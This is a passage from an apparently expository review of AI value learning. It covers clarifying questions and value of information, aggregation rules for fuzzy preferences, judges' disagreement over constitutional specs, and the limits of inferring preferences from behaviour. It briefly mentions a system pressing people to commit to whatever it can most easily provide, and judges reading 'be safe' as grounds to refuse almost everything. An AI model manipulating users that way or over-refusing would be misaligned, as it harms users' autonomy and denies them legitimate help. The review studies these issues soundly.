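It also holds for long sequences of actions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir considered a machine that watches an expert and infers a probability distribution over reward functions, which score situations much as utility functions score outcomes. They proved that the machine's best policy, or rule specifying an action for every situation, is the optimal one for the average of the reward functions. A policy determines how often the machine can expect to be in each situation, and its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by those frequencies, with later visits counting for less. Since the frequencies don't depend on which reward function is right, the machine can average the rewards first and then plan.

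*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this result to continuous problems and uses it to show that a network can output a single reward function without losing anything. Under the paper's assumptions, a network with enough training data converges on the average of the candidate reward functions that the evidence leaves open. Someone who saw only that average couldn't tell whether it combined guesses about one exact preference or was a deliberate compromise between competing preferences.

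The proof assumes that the machine learns nothing more about the reward function while it follows the policy. If it could learn partway through which function was right, it could act differently depending on the function, and the frequencies would then depend on which one was right. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes Russell's point that an AI with nothing left to learn acts as if it had a single, definite objective.

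### What a question is worth

An invented example shows where the two conditions lead to different choices. The dinner host can seat his guest at the noisy table with her old friends (a), at the quiet table of strangers (b), or at a moderately noisy table with a couple of friends (c). One utility function, U_A, is higher when she sits with old friends, and the other, U_B, is higher when her table is quiet. Each has a weight of one half, and phoning the guest to ask lowers utility by 1 on the same scale.

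| Option | U_A | U_B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: noisy table | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b: quiet table | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c: table in between | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the host can't ask, he should choose c in either case.

Suppose the host can phone her to ask what she prefers. If her objective is uncertain, she has one of the two utility functions and knows which. Whatever she answers, he can give her a seat that scores 10, so asking yields 10 − 1 = 9, which beats the 6 he gets from choosing c without asking. If her objective is fuzzy and he has settled on the equal mixture, nothing she tells him will change the weights. He will still choose c, so asking yields 6 − 1 = 5, and he should seat her without phoning.

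The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects a choice to turn out if he gets the answer first, leaving aside what the question costs. It is 10 − 6 = 4 when the guest's objective is uncertain and 0 when it is fuzzy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Howard's of 1966. They write the value of a question q as

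VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under the current beliefs b, y is a possible answer, and b_y stands for the beliefs after hearing it. A system should ask a question only if the question's value exceeds the utility lost by asking it.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) derives the same quantity from regret, the loss that a person risks by taking the best available action instead of the one she would take with full information. The host's expected regret about c is 4 if the guest has an exact preference. If her preference is fuzzy, his expected regret is 0, because he already has full information and still chooses c. The table in between still scores 4 points less than the best seat on each function, but that shortfall comes from the conflict in her preferences, so calling her would not reduce it.

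Dong and colleagues tested the rule on language models that had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease from a patient's messages, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, their method scored 14.14. A common alternative is to ask questions until the model's confidence passes a set threshold, and the best version of this scored 11.49. The value of information rises with the stakes, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for them. These tasks always had a correct animal or disease to find, and in a further test with flight bookings each user had a hidden reward function, so the results support the rule only for uncertain objectives.

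The usual way of estimating the value of a question also assumes that the question has an answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have an assistant draw a possible intent from its current beliefs, simulate how a user with that intent would reply, and estimate how well it could then act. On a benchmark of household tasks, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were language models that the researchers had given a definite intent. If the host used this method with a fuzzy guest, he would imagine her asking for the noisy table half the time and the quiet one the other half, and would value the phone call at 4, unless someone had adapted the method to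 allow for her having no definite intent.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a question has no positive information value if the answer changes neither the system's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the quality of its later actions. The question may still be polite, and the guest might enjoy being consulted. It may also lead her to commit herself to the quiet table, in the way Chang thinks people commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par. If the host takes her commitment as her new objective, b now scores 10, but whether he should do so is an extrapolation choice. A system that judged itself by people's new objectives would benefit from pressing them to commit themselves, especially to whatever it could most easily provide.

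### When an objective is partly fuzzy

A preference can be fuzzy while there is still something to learn about it. The guest may care about both friends and quiet, with no exact ranking between them, but one of the two clearly deserves more weight and the host doesn't know which. Suppose the right weight on U_A is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The average weight is 0.5, so without asking he would choose c and expect 6. If he learns that the weight is 0.8, he can choose the noisy table, which scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. If he learns that it is 0.2, he can choose the quiet table, which also scores 8. Learning the weight is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2, and he should still ask, because he expects 7 after subtracting 1 for the call. He should ask only about the weight, since also asking which function is *really* hers would gain him nothing.

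Other pairs of weights give different results:

| Possible weights on U_A, equally likely | Best score once he knows the weight | Value of information | Score after paying to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 for certain | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The top row shows the purely uncertain objective, and the bottom row shows the purely fuzzy one. At 0.7 or 0.3, the host has no reason to prefer asking. At 0.6 or 0.4, there is something he doesn't know about the guest, but no option would be better than c whatever he learned, so the answer wouldn't help him.

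The host may also be unsure whether her preference is fuzzy. Let q be the probability that she has an exact preference, equally likely to be U_A or U_B, and suppose that otherwise the equal mixture is right. If she can tell him that she has no ranking, asking yields 10 with probability q and 6 otherwise, minus 1 for the call. On average, this beats the 6 he gets without asking whenever q is above 25 per cent.

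If he makes her name a table, and she picks one at random when she has no ranking, her answer is worth less. Suppose she names the noisy table. Seating her there scores 10 if she has an exact preference and only 5 if she doesn't, or 5 + 5q on average. Subtracting 1 for the call leaves more than 6 only if q is above 40 per cent. So a system that accepts only a choice between two options, the format of most preference data, should be slower to ask than one that lets people say they have no ranking.

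### Waiting, exploring and keeping options open

The host could leave her seat unassigned until she arrives and watch whom she talks to. The good seats fill up while he waits, so waiting, like asking, is worthwhile only if he might learn something that changes his choice. Arbital suggests that an AI with the right kind of learnable objective would be cautious of its own accord if it knew that another month of learning would make it much better at large undertakings. If the AI instead had a fuzzy objective whose weights the designers had already fixed, it would gain nothing from another month of studying people's values, though it might still need the month to study the world. Similarly, a host who doesn't know how noisy the tables will be has the same reason to wait whether his objective is fuzzy or uncertain.

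*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes what a system should do while it can still learn its reward function. The system has to balance getting reward now, learning what the reward is, and preserving its ability to pursue the true reward later. People wouldn't want a household robot to learn how they like their walls painted before it would bake a cake. The robot therefore acts while still uncertain, but is penalized for actions that reduce what it could still achieve under the candidate reward functions, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the average of these reductions over the candidates, and it applies only when the robot picks its next action. This lets the robot begin an ambitious plan and pause to ask just before a step that would close off an option.

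The dinner example shows why the source of the weights matters. Before the host seats his guest, he can still achieve 10 on either function. Once he has seated her irrevocably at c, he can achieve only 6 on either, so the formula gives an average reduction of 4. If her objective is uncertain, this is the value of the information he has given up. If it is fuzzy, the formula still gives 4, because it uses only the weights, but he has lost nothing under the mixture, since the best available score is 6 both before and after. The penalty would therefore make a system hesitate before taking an action that is already the best one under the mixture. Its designers might want that in case they change their minds about the weights, but the mixture itself provides no reason for it.

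Sometimes the easiest way to learn is to act and wait for a complaint. Suppose the host seats his guest at the noisy table and moves her if she objects, which reduces the value by 1. When her objective is uncertain, he can expect 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, which is better than phoning first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that when users could easily correct their assistant afterwards, it often concluded that a question would add nothing. With a fuzzy objective, the host has no reason to test her reaction, since neither a complaint nor silence would reveal an exact preference. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training AI systems to play assistance games, lists the incentive to interact with the user and resolve uncertainty among the advantages of these games, though that incentive disappears once there is no uncertainty left to resolve.

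### Mistaking one for the other

Suppose the guest's preference is fuzzy and the host treats it as uncertain. He phones, and she names the noisy table because of how he phrased the question. He seats her there and believes the outcome is worth 9. Under the mixture, it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, which is 2 less than if he had chosen c without phoning. If he phones again and she names the quiet table, his credences may return to one half, and asking will seem as valuable to him as it did at the start.

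Robots that learn from comparisons can make a related mistake. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) criticises a method in which a robot shows a person two movements, asks which she prefers, and selects its questions by how unsure it is of her answer. The robot rated a pair of almost identical movements as highly as a pair that would have told it something about her preferences. The person found the similar pair hard to judge, and every candidate reward function explained either answer equally well. A person's answer is also hard to predict when she has no ranking of the two movements, so a robot that selects questions this way will tend to pick those comparisons. The paper recommends choosing questions by how much information the answer is likely to provide about the reward function. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that even this can favour information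 irrelevant to the task.

The opposite mistake is to settle too early. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually preferred cheaper ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The assistant has two reward functions. One weights an hour nine times as heavily as a dollar, and the other does the reverse. The $2 flight has the best average score, −35, though neither function ranks it first. If one of the functions matches Alice's preference exactly, asking her would lead to a flight that scores −18 under that function. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant check with her.

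Their other example is harder to classify. Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake, and they conclude that at least one way of inferring her preferences gives a wrong answer with high confidence. They recommend falling back on uncertainty about her true reward function. This makes sense if she has one, but she may want both to be healthy and to eat cake, with no exact weight on either. In that case, she will probably keep saying "toast" however often the assistant asks.

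At the dinner, the host scores 6 instead of 9 if he treats an uncertain objective as fuzzy. The loss grows if he faces the same choice repeatedly. Over a hundred dinners, he would score 600 by always choosing c and 999 by asking once and acting on the answer. This is a small version of Dai's worry about an AI that uses vast resources to pursue values nobody has.

For a single dinner, settling too early loses 3 points and asking a pointless question loses 2, but these figures depend on how good the compromise is. If the table in between scored 8 on both functions instead of 6, the losses would be 1 and 4. The host would then need to be more than 50 per cent sure that his guest had an exact preference for phoning her to make sense, even if she were free to say that she had none.

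## Rules for turning a fuzzy preference into an objective

The dinner host handled his guest's fuzzy preference by adding two utility functions with equal weights. He would still have chosen the table in between if he had multiplied the two scores for each table or taken the lower one. But different rules often lead to different choices, and then someone has to decide which rule to use. In Armstrong's population-ethics case, H's answers split 45-15-40 between total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and a compromise, and an AI's designers must turn these answers into an objective before the AI can act on them.

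### Six rules for one case

Suppose the AI has to choose one of four policies, each leading to a different future population. On each view, 0 stands for the worst population that could come about and 1 for the best. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Policy | Total view | Average view | Compromise view |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

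Six rules for combining the views give these results:

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the most common view | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | P |
| Add, with weights 45-15-40 | 0.53 | 0.735 | 0.615 | 0.6 | Q |
| Add, with equal weights | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | R |
| Take the minimum | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | S |
| Take a smooth minimum (β = 10) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.60 | S |
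| Multiply, with weights 45-15-40 | 0 | 0.614 | 0.597 | 0.600 | Q |

Each of the four policies scores highest under at least one rule. Armstrong proposes rounding, both kinds of addition and a smooth minimum in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, and he considers them all valid because nobody has defined how to resolve such cases. The rules still differ in ways that give designers reasons to prefer one to another.

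Rounding makes total utilitarianism the whole objective. The AI then chooses P, although P comes last on both views H endorsed in the other 55 runs. The choice is also easily reversed. If three of the runs that ended in total utilitarianism had ended in the compromise instead, the compromise would have led by 43 to 42 and the AI would have chosen Q. It would also have chosen Q if the designers had counted two versions of total utilitarianism separately, with 25 runs and 20, because the compromise would then have been the most common view.

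Weighting the scores by H's own weights and adding them gives a more stable result. R overtakes Q only if the average view has more than a quarter of the weight, which would take more than ten extra runs. Splitting a view in two makes no difference, since its weight is also split.

Armstrong suggests equal weights for designers who worry that value is fragile, meaning that an outcome could be terrible if it leaves out even one thing people care about. Equal weights protect the average view, which H seldom endorsed, but they depend on how the designers draw up the list. If the list includes total utilitarianism twice, Q and R tie at 0.65.

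The minimum protects every view on the list by ranking each policy by its lowest score. It takes no account of how often H endorsed a view, so one eccentric reflection in a hundred could overrule the other 99. The designers would need a threshold for admitting views. The minimum also ignores any improvement that leaves the lowest score unchanged. A smooth minimum responds to such improvements:

−(1/β) ln( (1/n) Σ exp(−βu_i) )

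Here u_i is the policy's score on view i, n is the number of views, and β controls how much the lowest score dominates. The formula approaches the ordinary average as β approaches 0, and the minimum as β becomes very large. Nothing H said determines β, but the choice in this example depends on it. With equal weights in the formula, the choice changes from R to S when β reaches about 6.6. With H's weights instead, it changes from Q to S at about 2.6.

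In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested functions of this type on simulated agents with several objectives. They wanted to favour the worst-served objective without disregarding the others, and they expected a strict minimum to become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. One of the functions replaces each score u with 1 − exp(−cu) and adds the results. When c equals β, it ranks options exactly as the smooth minimum does, because both depend only on the sum of the terms exp(−βu_i). In one test, an agent carried bottles along a corridor and lost points if it dropped and broke one. An agent using a related function, which gives more weight to gains, learned this task faster than one using the best earlier method. This test measured learning speed, so it gives no reason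 to think that H would accept the compromise.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its view's weight and multiplies the results. A score of 0 on any view rules a policy out, however little weight the view has. A low score above 0 does less damage when the view has less weight. Q scores only 0.1 on the average view, but that view's weight is 0.15, so the score reduces Q's product by only 29 per cent and Q narrowly beats S.

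### Putting the views on one scale

All these rules except rounding compare numbers from different views, which don't share a unit. In the earlier example of two worlds, the larger had 5 billion more in total wellbeing and the smaller had 5 more in average wellbeing. Adding the raw figures would give the average practically no influence. Normalisation first puts the functions on a common scale.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain why a theory can't supply the scale itself. Many moral theories specify only how large differences in value are relative to each other, for example that one is twice as large as another. If a function U represents such a theory, so does kU + c, for any positive k and any c, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The choice of k makes no difference within a theory, but it determines how much influence the theory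 has when it is added to another.

The scores in the example run from the worst possible population to the best. A designer might instead run each scale from the worst of the four policies to the best. The total view scores the four policies between 0.5 and 1, so the change doubles the differences between those scores. With equal weights, Q now wins by 0.57 to R's 0.52, although none of the views has changed.

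Another drawback of a scale that depends on the available policies is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the AI's preference between the others. Suppose a disastrous fifth policy is added that scores 0 on all three views. It restores the total view's full range, and the AI now prefers R to Q, by 0.72 to 0.63.

Another method gives each view's function the same variance. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss it as variance voting. With equal weights, it also selects Q instead of R from the original four policies. Its result depends on the set of policies too, because adding one changes the variances.

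Running the scale over every possible population avoids this dependence, but someone has to decide which populations are possible. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley raises a similar difficulty for fixed exchange rates between total and average wellbeing. He argues that a rate might look sensible for the present population but leave average wellbeing with no real influence once new technology allowed a much larger population.

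The rules require different information about the scores. Addition requires a common unit, but moving one view's zero point doesn't affect the order of the policies, because it changes every policy's sum by the same amount. The weighted product gives the same order if all the scores on one view are multiplied by ten, but moving a view's zero can change the order. If the average view's zero moved up to what is now 0.1, Q's product would fall to 0 and R would win with 0.587 to S's 0.584. The minimum depends on both the unit and the zero. So a designer who can defend a natural zero, such as a population whose lives are all neutral, but can't defend a common unit has some reason to prefer the product.

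MacAskill and his co-authors also think that the right rule depends on how fully the theories can be compared. Where full comparison is possible, their default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest total score, with each theory's score weighted by one's credence in it. They developed this approach for people who are uncertain about morality. In their example, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If there is a correct answer, her credences are natural weights, because they measure how likely she thinks each theory is to be right. H's figures aren't credences, so using them as weights requires a separate justification.

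### Keeping several functions

A designer could also decline to combine the views. The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, with one gamble ranked above another only when all the functions agree.

If the set consists of H's three views, none of the four policies ranks above another, because in any pair each policy does better than the other on at least one view. But suppose the AI can also use a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of Q and a 60 per cent chance of R. The lottery's expected scores are 0.62 on the total view, 0.64 on the average view and 0.72 on the compromise. S scores 0.6 on all three, so the lottery is better than S on every view.

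This counts against using the minimum to choose S. H would prefer the lottery under any of the three views, provided she judged lotteries by their expected score. For the same reason, no set of weights would make S win under addition. A designer could still defend S by arguing that an AI should not gamble with future populations. Alternatively, the designer could apply the minimum to lotteries as well, and this lottery would then beat S by 0.62 to 0.60.

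P, Q and R remain, and the set gives no reason to choose between them. Picking freely among unranked options can also leave someone worse off after a series of choices. The graduate from the earlier example might swap the law job with the extra £500 for the design job, since neither ranks above the other, and then swap the design job for the law job without the £500. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up definitely worse off than when she started. She could avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but she would have to remember her earlier choices.

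In a parliament of views, each view gets seats in proportion to its support, and its members vote on what to do. With 45, 15 and 40 seats, Q defeats P by 55 votes to 45, and defeats both R and S by 85 to 15. The vote uses only each view's ranking of the options, so it needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake for each view. R scores 0.9 more than Q on the average view, yet that view's 15 members still lose by 85 to 15. If they could trade votes, they might support others on matters they cared little about in return for support on this one.

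Eckersley lists parliaments among the proposals that he thinks still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. The seats do act as an exchange rate, since someone has to decide how many each view gets. Majority voting can also produce cycles. If three equally large groups rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

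Circles of this kind are central to Eckersley's argument that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. The simplest set that Eckersley discusses leads to this argument:

1. Take a small population of very happy people. Make them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse than the original population.
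2. Replace this with an equally large population in which everyone is equally well off, at a level just above that of the people added. If enough people were added, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Make everyone in the equal population very slightly better off. This is an improvement.
4. Lives in this huge population are still barely worth living, so the small, very happy population is at least as good.

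The first three steps imply that the huge population is better than the small one, and the fourth contradicts this, so every complete ranking must violate at least one step. According to Eckersley, learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this, because a learned utility function is also a complete ranking, and people's answers to pairwise questions will reflect the same conflict.

Eckersley considers two ways of loosening the ranking. One is a partial order, which allows the AI to treat some pairs as incomparable. Leaving only the comparison in step 4 open doesn't work, because the first three steps still imply that the huge population is better. Eckersley's first theorem generalises this by showing that an AI can escape such a circle only if it leaves at least two of the circle's comparisons open.

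The other way is to use a probability distribution over complete rankings, so that the AI might give a 70 per cent probability to one population being better than another. He proves that, in a circle of n + 1 steps, the AI must then give at least one step a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being violated. With four steps, this is at least 25 per cent. Every ranking in the distribution violates at least one step, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below a quarter.

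The theorems set a minimum amount of indecision for anyone who wants to respect all the principles to some degree, but they don't determine which comparisons to leave open. The second theorem also becomes weak for long circles, and guarantees only a 1 per cent chance of violation for a circle of a hundred steps. Someone willing to reject one principle outright can keep a complete ranking. Some philosophers do this, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build their choice into an AI while there is so little agreement on which principle to give up.

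The two approaches also differ in how the AI can act. When a partial order leaves the best options unranked, the AI could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random, treat the options as equally good, or search for something clearly better. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. With a distribution, the AI can also use the probability that each policy is best. Treated as probabilities, H's answers give P a 45 per cent chance of being the best policy, Q 40 and R 15. Choosing the policy most likely to be best would mean choosing P, which amounts to rounding. Eckersley suggests requiring a minimum lead over the runner-up and asking for supervision otherwise. If the minimum were ten percentage points, the AI would ask, because P leads Q by only five. He also considers choosing at random among the policies that are sufficiently likely to be best, in proportion to their probabilities. The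 AI would then never choose S, which isn't the best policy on any view.

Eckersley calls both partial orders and probability distributions over rankings "uncertain" objectives, but they suit different conditions. He introduces partial orders for people torn between aims they can't trade off, which is a fuzzy objective. He writes that the natural justification for a distribution is that a correct ranking exists but is unknown, and perhaps unknowable. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will be less inclined to disempower others.

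### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models often state their objectives in ordinary language. They write principles for the model's behaviour in a document called a constitution or model specification, and use it in training. In constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, a model judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and the developers train on its judgments. Much like H's three views, such a document still has to be turned into an objective. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't settle what to do when the principles conflict.

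The researchers measured how much the method of applying a list of principles affects the result. Language models inferred principles from three sets of human choices between chatbot responses, and the researchers used these principles to predict further choices in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and gave a verdict. In the other, each principle that applied had one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The language model predicted people's choices correctly in 64.5 per cent of cases and the majority vote in 60.7 per cent, so neither was accurate enough to count as the obvious reading of the list. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, agreement between the methods rose to 78 per cent.

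Models can also disagree about how to apply a single principle. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85 per cent. Some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies at all, since it is hard to know how a response to a request for spreadsheet help could show such a desire.

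In the largest of these studies, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for conflicts between values. They paired values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50 per cent on IT costs. The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

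That figure doesn't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, and models from different companies may diverge because their developers want different things. A better test is how well judges agree when they apply the same document. Zhang and colleagues asked three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check 5,000 responses by OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Claude judged that 48 per cent of the responses violated it, and the other two judged that about 36 per cent each did. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, an OpenAI model had given a parent the home-schooling science curriculum they asked for, without evolution or climate change. o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while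 Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy.

Judges can also disagree because one of them is careless, which better judges would fix. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) separates the two causes by having models use a detailed constitution to label conversations as harmful or not. In 93 per cent of the disagreements between the small model GPT-5.4 Nano and the much stronger Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged too much, typically because it reacted to a harmful word and missed the exception that followed. Three of the strongest models available at the time still had 191 disagreements. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model had cited a different but real provision, and a human could decide between them only by bringing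 in a prior view of how suspicious to be of users. Using more capable judges therefore removed mistakes but still left extrapolation choices to be made.

These choices can change a developer's safety figures. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges scored the same 40 tests of whether GPT-4o obeyed the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification. They found violations in 22.5, 35 and 42.5 per cent of the tests. The judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so their scores were more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often a particular model broke the rules.

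One remedy is to tell judges how to read a rule, much as principles of interpretation guide courts. A study by He and colleagues tried twelve such instructions, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. But the number of instructions that had an effect ranged from a few to many, depending on the rule, and a developer still has to decide which reading to impose.

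He and colleagues also had a model reword ambiguous rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts match and rises as they divide more evenly. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty had an entropy of 0.265. After the model changed the rule to require that responses not promote or condone them, the entropy was 0.027. Most of the people who checked the new version saw no substantial change in meaning. But the original left unclear whether a response that does nothing to oppose torture, such as a soup recipe, complies, and under the new version it does. The low entropy also comes from a single model that applied the twelve instructions in turn, and different models might still disagree.

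A developer can also replace general principles with specific ones. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to behave consistently with their own explanations, the researchers note that a judge could read "be safe" as a reason to refuse almost everything, so they asked for exact refusal criteria and used several judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends adding varied examples to show what a principle means. Examples narrow the possible readings, but someone still has to decide how to extend them to new cases, as Armstrong's photographs of dogs illustrate.

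Measuring ambiguity would at least help developers find the clauses that need a decision. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask a varied group of people whether a policy permits or prohibits each of a set of cases. A case's ambiguity is 4x(1 − x), where x is the average judgement on a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted). The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly divided. It is also 1 when every reader is completely undecided, but the measure can separate indecision from disagreement. The researchers also tried simulated readers as a cheaper substitute for people. Across 20 policies on speech at universities, the simulated scores correlated at 0.48 with the human ones, which is useful for a first check but not enough to replace human readers.

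Drafters sometimes leave a text vague so that people who disagree can all accept it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues looked for this effect in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found that more ambiguous proposals did not win broader support across opposing groups. In a British experiment where an AI drafted statements for divided groups, more ambiguous statements drew fewer strong endorsements, and the number of people who disagreed hardly changed. These are only correlations, so something else about the vague statements may explain them. Still, the results give a developer little reason to expect that vague principles will make a model's objective more widely acceptable.

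## What evidence about a person can and cannot settle

Every rule for combining views needs some views to combine, and a system has to get them from evidence about a person. Suppose an assistant watches a man who goes to the dentist every six months and tries to work out what he wants. It could be unsure for any of three reasons:

- It hasn't collected enough data. It may not know whether he would still go if the price doubled, but it could find out by watching him after a price rise.
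- His behaviour can't reveal the answer. He may go because he wants healthy teeth or because he thinks he deserves the pain, and he might act the same way in either case. Evidence of another kind, such as how his brain reaches the decision, could settle the matter.
- There is no answer. Perhaps nothing about him determines exactly how much pain he would accept for another year of healthy teeth.

A learner that assigns probabilities to candidate utility functions represents all three the same way, by spreading probability over several candidates. A longer record of his behaviour is sure to help only if the problem is missing data.

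### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what a person's behaviour can't reveal about their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A learner observes only the person's behaviour and has to find a planner and a reward function that together would produce it. So that a shortage of data isn't a factor, they assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

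Suppose the man with the dentist appointment goes when the alternative is staying at home, but would instead take a pill that protected his teeth without drilling if someone offered it. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit this behaviour. The scores are invented.

| Explanation | Option he picks | Home | Dentist | Pill | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Highest score | 0 | 8 | 10 | Get him the pill |
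| Anti-rational, with the reward reversed | Lowest score | 0 | −8 | −10 | Keep him at home |
| Reward restates the behaviour | Highest score | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Nothing |

Under the rational explanation, he prefers 8 points to 0 and, when he can get the pill, 10 to 8. Under the anti-rational one, he hates healthy teeth but always does what he likes least, so he makes the same choices. The last pair gives him 1 point for doing whatever he would do in his situation and 0 for anything else. It reproduces his behaviour perfectly, but a helper who adopted this reward would have no reason to offer him the pill, because he scores 1 with or without it.

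Asking him what he wants doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour. If he says he wants healthy teeth, the anti-rational explanation is that he says so because it will get him the outcome he hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. They also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

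If a learner doesn't assume that a person is rational, it can't determine the person's reward function from behavior alone, even after observing what the person does in every situation. This gap is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. Choices don't determine the zero point or unit of a utility function, but neither affects which option is best. Several reward functions can also fit the evidence when the learner has observed the person in too few situations, but more varied observations can fix that if the person acts optimally.

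### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour also determines it, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
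2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into the pair whose reward restates it. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A pair that matches human judgement has to contain more information. It must specify how far each of the man's decisions falls short of his own aims, which the behaviour doesn't reveal.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. The anti-rational explanation is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

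Steps 1, 2 and 4 hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which a single character stood for the sensible pair, but they would first have to know which pair was sensible.

Step 3 is a conjecture. One argument for it uses an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person over time. Each full account would then contain many details that could have been different, each lengthening the program.

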